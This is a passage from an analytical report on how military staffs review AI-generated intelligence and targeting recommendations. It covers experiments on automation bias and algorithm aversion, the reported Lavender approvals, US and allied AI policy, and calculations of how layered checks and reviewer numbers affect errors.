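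Labelling some items can also raise trust in the unlabelled ones. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that putting warnings on some false headlines made people find the false headlines without warnings more believable. An officer who sees AI labels on half the paragraphs in a file may similarly assume that a person checked the other half. This is a good reason for software to apply the labels automatically, because an analyst in a hurry may forget.

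These people were all members of the public with little at stake and no way to look up the evidence. A staff officer has training, colleagues and an archive, and might respond to a label by opening the source. But by next year the same label might be on every document, and the officer might stop noticing it. A command could test this with little effort by planting a few false claims in exercise reports, varying the label, and counting how many officers open the source before they act.

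Such a trial could usefully compare the label "AI-generated" with one that names the missing check, such as "No one has opened the source for the cargo claim". Officers can do little with a general warning about a whole report if half their reports carry it. The specific label identifies one claim and a check that takes a few minutes. With that label on the Chinese ship report, officers would have known what to check before any aircraft took off.

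## Human review and what makes it work

A label such as "No one has opened the source for the cargo claim" helps only if someone then opens the source. Armed forces usually give that job to a human reviewer and often describe the reviewer as the last safeguard before a decision. In experiments, reviewers corrected a machine's mistakes in some settings and adopted them in others. How a staff organises the review seems to explain part of the difference.

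### What a reviewer can add

Suppose a draft report concludes that the freighter Calder Star is carrying missile parts, and a naval officer has to review it. She can do several things that checking software usually can't:

- She can get evidence the system never had, for example by phoning a liaison officer at the port or asking for a drone to photograph the crates.
- If she has worked in Tarn, she may know that the firm that services missiles there also sells irrigation pumps.
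- She can notice that the story is odd, because a navy with its own supply ships has little reason to send missile parts through a civilian port.
- She can refuse to pass the report on.

Knowledge is of little use without that last power. An analyst noticed the changes at Minab in 2019, but the remark never reached a commander.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, makes a broader case for human judgement, arguing that models leave out moral, human and contextual factors. His main historical example is the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead and units inflated the counts to please their superiors. Someone who knew why units reported those numbers would have interpreted them differently from a computer that only added them up. This historical argument doesn't show how often reviewers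 notice such distortions.

### Approving and checking

A reviewer approves a report by reading it and deciding whether it looks right. To check it independently, she has to go to the evidence, work out her own answer and compare it with the report's. Both procedures end with the same signature, so a commander can't tell which one took place. Language models write fluently and their false claims tend to look right, so approval is least effective at catching fabricated content.

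*PAUSE* (2026) describes a similar distinction from psychology, which Shaw and Nave draw between cognitive offloading, in which people delegate a task but keep reasoning about it, and cognitive surrender, in which they adopt the machine's output with minimal scrutiny. An officer is offloading if she lets software find the passages and then reads them, but surrendering if she signs because the software found passages.

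Many people who say they check a model's output do so only when something seems wrong. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Some relied on gut instinct to decide when to check, which catches strange answers but lets plausible errors through. Questioning the same model again adds little, yet 30% of the students' comments that described verification in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) referred to doing this. These are self-reports from civilians, and people probably overstate how carefully they check.

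### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice from a machine, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Some Maven users apparently made the second mistake when they expected the software to flag old intelligence.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification systems, and partly to an established practice of using the automated settings by default. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes made the reverse mistake. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*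 (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

Researchers measure the two tendencies with a pair of rates, which *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines as follows:

overreliance = wrong AI answers the person accepted / all wrong AI answers

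underreliance = right AI answers the person rejected / all right AI answers

In an invented example, an AI system proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are valid. A reviewer who approves everything has 100% overreliance and no underreliance, and makes 90 right decisions. A more careful colleague approves four of the ten invalid targets (40% overreliance) and rejects nine of the 90 valid ones (10% underreliance). She is less accurate, with 87 right decisions, but if wrongly striking a place is 20 times as bad as delaying a valid strike, her mistakes do 89 units of harm and the first reviewer's do 200.

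### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave a recommendation, and the person could keep or change their first answer. They randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

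People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice pictures, when guessing would have given 2.5, so most had good reason to listen to an adviser. The experiment shows who defers to a machine more readily, but it is weaker evidence of who defers too much. Staffs adopting AI tools have some reason to be cautious about brief introductory courses, which might take people from no background to the middling level at which deference peaked. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't test a course, and people with different backgrounds probably differ in other ways too.

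Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, using only the easier pictures, where people could see the right answer for themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, rates that are low partly because many of the trials had correct advice. A statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice predicted 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

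Cadets also changed their answers more often for a well-tested adviser (8.5% of the time) than for one still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. The public hardly distinguished between levels of testing, but the cadets' response is a good reason to show reviewers a system's measured error rate.

Military training may explain the cadets' resistance, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also got 77% of practice pictures right, against 52% for the public, although the statistical model adjusts for this difference. They took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

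Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude from this that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably inflated, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who was already right had nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easy trials in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 44% ≈ 519).

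Better evidence of aversion comes from serving personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the personnel were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion. The Australian Army Research Centre also ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that people may not consider an AI system's data at all.

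These results suggest that soldiers don't automatically obey a machine that recommends killing someone. They are weaker evidence about how a staff officer treats a summary, because nothing in a well-written paragraph shows that a life depends on it. Officers may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching, as one reader of Schneier's blog pointed out.

### Checking what a language model wrote

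*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the Bundeswehr University in Munich that comes much closer to an analyst's daily work. The 30 participants received 50 news articles and a set of intelligence questions about the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria, in a scenario set a few days after the attack.

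Some participants could use a language-model tool that searched the articles, answered questions with references and shortened texts. The others had the same articles without the tool. About a third of the articles were useful, and another third were distractions that merely contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas".

Under time pressure, the group with the tool produced better assessments, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. Nitzl and colleagues also found limits when information was ambiguous or contradictory. The experiment had 30 participants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and one author worked for the AI company Aleph Alpha. The experiment measured whether the tool helped overall. The researchers didn't plant false statements in the tool's answers to see who would notice, which a test of human review would need.

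Such measurements are scarce in intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for analysing public information, found no paper that evaluated whether AI support made decisions more accurate, faster or better calibrated.

Medicine has more evidence. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Their median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Access to good answers was evidently not enough for physicians to recognise and use them.

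Wrong advice can do much more harm than that trial suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
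|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists accepted wrong suggestions even though they had the mammograms in front of them. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures don't predict error rates in a hospital or a headquarters. But they show that even experts can come to trust a system after a run of correct answers and then accept its mistakes. Current language models are right more often than older ones, which gives reviewers more time to build up that trust.

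AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. A reviewer affected in this way could turn an uncertain draft into a firm conclusion, which would undo the benefit of using a model that abstains.

### When a person and a machine do better together

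*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people working with AI against people alone, and against either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set.

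The figures below are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations. A g of 0.64 means the average combination did about as well as someone at the 74th percentile of people working alone.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

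AI usually helped people, but a person and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in the earlier analysis this shortfall disappeared among studies from 2022–23. The shortfall reappeared in the 2026 analysis, although only 171 of its results allowed the comparison.

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination beat both when the person was better (+0.46) and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One team ran the same experiment on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues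 suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

A military reviewer is therefore likely to help most when she knows something the system doesn't, for example because she knows the port or has access to another source. Her position is then closer to the bird case. If she has only the summary to read, it is closer to the hotel-review case.

These averages don't show whether review is worthwhile. In the example of 100 targets, the careful reviewer stopped six of the ten invalid strikes, but such an analysis would count her review as a loss because she made fewer right decisions than the machine alone. The experiments also vary so much that an average is a poor guide to any one system. In the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they acknowledge that a second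 AI system used for auditing may have shared the first one's errors.

The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory and can't show cause, but it suggests a sensible way to divide the work. Software could match each claim to its source passage, while the officer judges whether the account is plausible and looks for new evidence.

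### The reported 20-second reviews of Lavender targets

Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, puts the number of targets in the early weeks of the campaign at more than 37,000 and says many operators reportedly approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed 37,000 targets in about 206 hours.

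According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the Israeli military's general position is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. But that principle doesn't specify how long the decision should take or what the commander has to examine.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, longer reviews alone would not have solved the problem. An operator who carefully applies a rule that tolerates many errors will still approve many wrong targets, and only someone senior enough to change the rule can reduce that number.

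### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer.** The reviewer of the Calder Star report could read the three source reports and the question, write down what she thinks the cargo was, and only then open the draft. This should stop the draft from shaping her reading of the evidence. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, so the experiments can't show whether that helped, and they may understate automation bias in offices where the draft comes first. There is some evidence that making people pause helps. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that interfaces which made users choose between seeing an AI suggestion and seeing its confidence level, along with similar measures, reduced overreliance. The full procedure is plausible but unproven, and it uses up much of the time a summary saves.

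The evidence that easy access to the original source helps reviewers is indirect but fairly good. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that people rely on AI less when verifying its answer takes less effort than doing the task themselves, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as verification gets harder. A link to the exact passage is therefore more useful than an instruction to be careful. The reviewer still has to read the passage, because misused citations are more common than invented ones, as *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) also points out. Even then, she won't learn whether the source is out of date.

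**A second reviewer should work without seeing the first opinion.** As with software checkers, a second reviewer adds most when her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. If she sees that a colleague has approved the report, she may look less hard and miss the same errors. Hiding the first opinion plausibly helps, but none of the experiments described here measured how much it helps in practice. Two officers with the same training and the same file will also miss some of the same things, so the second should ideally come from another unit or have access to other sources.

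**Planted errors.** A staff can insert false claims into drafts and count how many its reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is about 80%, give or take 11 points. If they also found 12 real errors, there were probably about 15 in total, so they missed about three. These estimates are reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

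Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This finding supports the idea but doesn't test it directly. A planted error could end up in a real report, so software has to keep a list of them and remove every one before release.

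**Training.** The evidence is mixed because "training" can mean several things. Subject expertise seems to help, since the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. A small simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more highly trained radiology residents had less than a tenth of the odds of automation bias, but the paper calls for larger studies to confirm this.

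General warnings about AI look less useful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which a warning lowered people's trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of specific false content on their reasoning. An officer can agree that chatbots make things up and still believe what a chatbot wrote about the ship. Officers would probably learn more from practising on realistic drafts with known errors than from a lecture, but that also needs testing.

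Expertise takes years to acquire, and AI may slow the process. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that writing with AI can reduce the exchanges with mentors that teach junior analysts judgement. A service that saves time on drafting now could therefore have too few capable reviewers in ten years.

**A limit on items per hour.** At 20 seconds each, a reviewer could approve 180 targets in an hour, and nobody can open many sources at that speed. A limit would make proper checking possible but can't guarantee it, because a reviewer may still approve a file in 20 seconds and use the rest of the time for something else. In the aircraft experiment, people deferred to advice more when the task was harder, but the harder rounds changed several things at once, so the effect of time alone is unclear. In the German experiment,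 time pressure was the condition in which the AI tool helped, so hurried analysts may gain the most from AI and also have the least chance to catch its errors. A limit is plausible, and a staff could plant errors in the files to find the speed at which reviewers start to miss more of them.

### Whether a human in the process is a real safeguard

Critics argue that a human signature can hide the absence of human judgement. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that judgement risks becoming procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. The mammogram results support this concern, as does Minab, where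 several human reviews did not correct the error.

People also have their own biases. According to a reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare* on Schneier's blog, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

Defenders of human review can point to the cadets, who rarely followed wrong advice, and to the Israeli personnel, who were sceptical of the algorithm. In the Chinese ship case, people called off the boarding after looking at the intelligence again. Kahn and colleagues also argue that some failures blamed on automation bias are failures of command. If standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, whoever wrote them is at fault.

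Critics and defenders of human review are partly describing different kinds of review. A cadet who has studied a picture and committed to an answer is better placed to check AI output than an officer who receives a finished report under a deadline. The critics are probably right about reviews like the officer's, and the defenders have reasonable evidence about reviews like the cadet's. Calling both "a human in the loop" hides the difference, so a command that relies on human review should state what the reviewer has to examine and show how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

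Even good reviewers can't fully offset a large increase in the number of decisions. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) separates AI's effect on how people respond to recommendations from its effect on the scale and speed of attacks. Suppose a system proposes 340 targets a day, about the average rate in the Iran campaign, and 5% of them are wrong (an invented figure). Reviewers who accept 18.2% of wrong proposals, like the public in the aircraft experiment, would let through about three a day. Reviewers who accept wrong proposals as rarely as the cadets did would let through about 1.4. If the command doubled the number of proposals, this second group would let through nearly as many wrong targets as the first group did before the increase.

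## How much checking each decision requires

A reviewer who has to check every claim in every document will fall behind or start approving files without reading them. Staffs can avoid this by matching the amount of checking to the decision. One way is to use a decision gate, a point where work stops until someone confirms it has passed a named check.

Decisions should get more checking when the harm from an error would be harder to undo. An error in a background summary wastes some reading time, and the analyst can correct it the following week. Once a report has gone to forty readers, a correction has to reach all of them, and some will already have repeated the claim. If an error leads to a strike, correcting the analysis afterwards can't undo the deaths.

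### When a check is worth its time

A check is worth doing if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × d × L > C

Here p is the probability that the claim is false, d is the chance that the check would detect a false claim, L is the loss if someone acts on the false claim, and C is the cost of the check, including any delay.

In a fictional example, an officer is deciding whether to check a claim that the freighter Calder Star is carrying missile parts. Opening the reports and phoning the port would take 20 minutes. In this example, the claim has a 5% chance of being false, and the officer would find the error half the time. In a background summary, a false claim might waste two hours of one analyst's time, so the check would save 0.05 × 0.5 × 120 = 3 minutes on average, less than the 20 it takes. If forty readers would each lose two hours, it would save 120 minutes on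 average and be worthwhile. If the claim led to a mistaken boarding, sailors could die or a conflict could start. Even if a staff valued that loss at only 10,000 working hours, the check would be worth up to 250 hours of work.

Delay can change how much checking a decision requires. If a launcher is about to fire on a city, people may die during 20 minutes of checking, so a commander may reasonably act on weaker evidence. A check can be worthless however high the stakes are. For example, if a claim came from a database that is wrong, looking it up there again has a d of zero.

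The checks a claim must pass have to depend on how someone will use it, because the use can change after the first check. In the Chinese ship case, a chatbot's answer to one analyst became a circulated report and then the basis for a planned boarding. The boarding required a stricter check than the analyst's own notes did.

A written gate should also state what happens if time runs out before the checks are finished. For a strike on a building, the safe default is to wait. A warning that an enemy is about to attack friendly troops should go out at once, marked as unconfirmed, because holding it back could be worse than a false alarm.

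### What the US rules require

US law is clearer about who decides than about what that person must check. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that commanders are responsible for lethal targeting decisions, but the law sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

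The laws of war require commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and a sound decision depends on accurate facts. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* distinguishes deaths that a commander foresaw and weighed from deaths caused by misidentifying the target. Even a commander who weighs the harm carefully can hit a school if the target file wrongly lists it as a naval base.

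The best-known US rule on military AI is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. It mainly requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is looser than requiring a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discussed the directive's original version, found that phrase nowhere in Pentagon policy at the time. An organisation that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must take it through a demanding senior review unless it is exempt. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), one exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend a base against sudden mass attacks.

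The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets. It appears not to cover a chatbot that summarises a cargo list, because the chatbot isn't a weapon. Maven is a harder case because it proposes targets but doesn't fire on them. A rule about autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the Minab strike or the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, because in both cases people acted on bad intelligence. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the directive also binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA or its armed drones.

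At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace not contemplated when the directive was written. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. But his examples were mine-hunting drones and missile interceptors, so an update could easily leave out analysis software.

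Targeting doctrine comes closer to regulating the intelligence itself. According to the Los Angeles Times, the version revised in April 2026 requires commanders and planners to distinguish military from civilian objects. A command should also set guidance for limiting civilian injuries and consider criteria for positive identification, which means deciding that a target matches its description in the file. Once there is a target list, the commander may order target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. Either new imagery or such a disagreement could have exposed the error at Minab.

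Under the doctrine, vetting is an "optional process". One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". If so, the Pentagon would lose little by making it compulsory at that stage. An optional check is weak because a commander who is short of time can choose to skip it.

An earlier manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff seems stricter than the newer doctrine. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes the manual's rules for citing sources in each target's electronic folder and reports that a target had to be vetted before intelligence agencies could approve it. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) notes that the manual also warned, in bold type, that careless target development could do strategic harm to the United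 States and its allies. But the manual and the doctrine are different documents, so the word "optional" in the doctrine doesn't prove that the Pentagon has loosened its rules.

### The January 2026 strategy and its gaps

In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) orders staff to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and directs officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Project leaders must report how fast they deploy AI, and other measures track its use and effect on missions. The public text has no rule on checking a model's output before someone acts on it, though the classified annexes might contain one.

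The 30-day target makes gates harder to set. Each time the model changes, a staff has to measure again how often the model invents facts and how often reviewers notice. If measuring takes six weeks and a new model arrives every two months, the staff will spend most of its time using a model with unknown error rates.

The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, which include verification and continuous monitoring. The GAO published a review of ten AI projects on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. This may be partly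 because some projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles are in a memo, not a department instruction.

The Pentagon has a binding rule for checking AI-generated code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats such code as unverified input. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function that affects security or safety, and teams must record which models and versions they used. Replacing "code" with "intelligence claim" would give a good first draft of a rule for analysts.

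There seems to be no common rule for how much checking AI-assisted intelligence requires. BOL News reported that, according to officials familiar with the military's AI programmes, different parts of government use different systems and safety standards, and there is no single framework for independently verifying what the tools produce. Directives 203 and 206 don't provide one, since neither mentions language models.

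### Britain, NATO, China and India

Britain's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It sets out how teams should apply five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It covers the whole life of an AI system but deals mainly with how teams build, test and approve it. An approved system can still produce false claims, so analysts need to check its claims separately.

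NATO members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including reliability, and explainability and traceability. Traceability is a reason to keep a record of sources, but the principles don't specify how many sources a strike decision needs or who must read them.

Chinese military researchers have written about similar risks. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the US threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, draws on journals, patents and procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In a 2024 paper, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and civilian universities called existing language models unsuitable for direct use on open-source intelligence because they hallucinate. An earlier paper from the academy recommended introducing the technology gradually, evaluating the results, alternating human and AI work on a product, and developing ways to trace AI-generated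 content. An article in the PLA's newspaper also made the point that models can't replace up-to-date intelligence.

These are researchers' proposals, and Recorded Future cautions that its sources don't necessarily reflect official policy. They are therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese staff does before a strike, but they do weaken the argument that China will ignore the problem.

Mallick (2026), a retired Indian major general, sorts AI tasks by the human's role. Where people keep full control, they analyze and approve every intelligence report before it goes out. For urgent or fast-moving missions, the AI acts while a person watches and can intervene. Some missions allow little time for review, but urgency is a poor guide to how much harm an error would do. A strike can be urgent and irreversible, and a rule based on urgency alone would give it less review than a routine report.

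### The dispute over speed

Defenders of the January strategy argue that a slow force will lose to a fast one. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as testing and contracting as operational risks.

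There are good reasons for the slogans. A commander who observes, decides and acts before the enemy has an advantage, and an hour of delay can let a launcher escape and fire. Michael told senators that a future interceptor might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. Older procedures also caused errors, because people make mistakes when they copy coordinates. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff used to move detections between eight or nine systems by hand. Newer models may also be more reliable, so a long approval process could leave soldiers with worse ones.

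Critics testified on 16 September 2026 at a Washington hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body with co-chairs from both parties. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio's report opens with their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The list includes no serving official or contractor, so the hearing did not test the argument for speed. According to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026), the senators who sought inquiries into Minab and the Chinese ship were similarly concerned that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance.

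Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think the Pentagon was right to remove old barriers but has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. In May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators or lawyers. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued in June, calls for reliable and controllable AI but assigns no office or money to assure it. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because operators who don't know how a model fails will stop trusting it and work around it. The Pentagon had already missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations.

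Much of the disagreement comes from using "speed" to mean both how fast the Pentagon adopts a model and how fast a commander acts on its output. A staff can install a new model within 30 days and still spend 20 minutes on each target file. The strongest examples for acting quickly involve missiles and launchers, where a person may have no time to check anything and the safeguards have to be in the design. These examples give little reason to hurry a decision about a building that has been on a target list for ten years. Critics should want checks that staff can complete quickly, since an analyst with more files than they can review will look for ways to avoid the process.

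Congress is unlikely to settle this soon. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House narrowly passed its fiscal 2027 defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the Iran war, and the Senate bill had not moved by the autumn recess.

### How the checks combine

Suppose a model working from memory makes 10 false claims in every 100. Retrieval prevents 60% of them, which leaves 4. An AI check catches 80% of those, leaving 0.8, and a human reviewer catches half of the rest, leaving 0.4. These rates are invented to illustrate how three imperfect checks can together remove 96% of the errors.

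The calculation assumes that each check works as well on errors that earlier checks missed as on ordinary errors. That is optimistic, because false claims that survive one check tend to be harder to catch. If the AI check caught only 40% of the false claims that retrieval missed, 1.2 would remain instead of 0.4.

A false entry in the database is a bigger problem. Retrieval finds the entry, the AI check confirms that the claim matches it, and the claim reaches the reviewer unchanged. If the reviewer has only the same file, she will pass it too. In the last two columns of the table, one of the ten false claims comes from such an entry. The reviewer catches half of the invented claims in every column. She also catches half of the database errors if she has another source, and none otherwise.

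| False claims per 100 | All 10 invented | One from the database, reviewer has another source | One from the database, reviewer has the same file |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After retrieval | 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| After the AI check | 0.8 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| After the reviewer | 0.4 | 0.86 | 1.36 |

In the last column, the database error's share of the total rises from a tenth to nearly three quarters. Raising the AI check's detection rate from 80% to 95% would cut the total from 1.36 to 1.09. Giving the reviewer another source, such as a recent image or a colleague who knows the town, would cut it to 0.86.

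The remaining errors matter more when a decision rests on several claims. Suppose each strike depends on five claims, staff delete every false claim they catch, and the remaining errors are independent. About 22 of every 1,000 target files would contain at least one false claim if 0.4 false claims were left, and about 72 would if 1.36 were left. A command might accept those rates for background reading but would be unlikely to accept them for strikes.

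### Reviewers and hours

If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets, roughly the number on the first day in Iran, takes 333 hours of work. That would occupy 14 people working nonstop for 24 hours, or 42 people each working one eight-hour shift. A second, independent review of each target would raise the number of eight-hour shifts to 84. The one person left on Centcom's civilian-harm team would have needed 42 working days to review every target once.

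Fifteen reviewers on eight-hour shifts could check the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven that puts the system's capacity at 5,000 targets in a day, which would take 209 reviewers. A command that buys faster targeting software without adding reviewers is in effect choosing to spend less time checking each target.

Starting the review early would greatly reduce the first day's work. Two people could review 1,000 files in about 21 working days. If 2% of sites change their use each year, fewer than two in 1,000 would change in the month before the attack. Staff can't review mobile targets in advance. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets are mobile and need the full 20-minute review on the day, while the other 800 need a two-minute look at the latest image. The day's work would then take about 93 hours and require 12 people instead of 42.

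Twenty minutes is also an invented figure, and it covers only reading existing evidence. Collecting new evidence takes far longer. The effort to update the North Korean targets took a year.

### Minimum checks for each decision

The table is the author's synthesis of the evidence and is not the policy of any armed force. Each row sets a minimum, and a commander could reasonably ask for more.

| Decision | Cost of an error | Minimum checks | If time runs out |
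|---|---|---|---|
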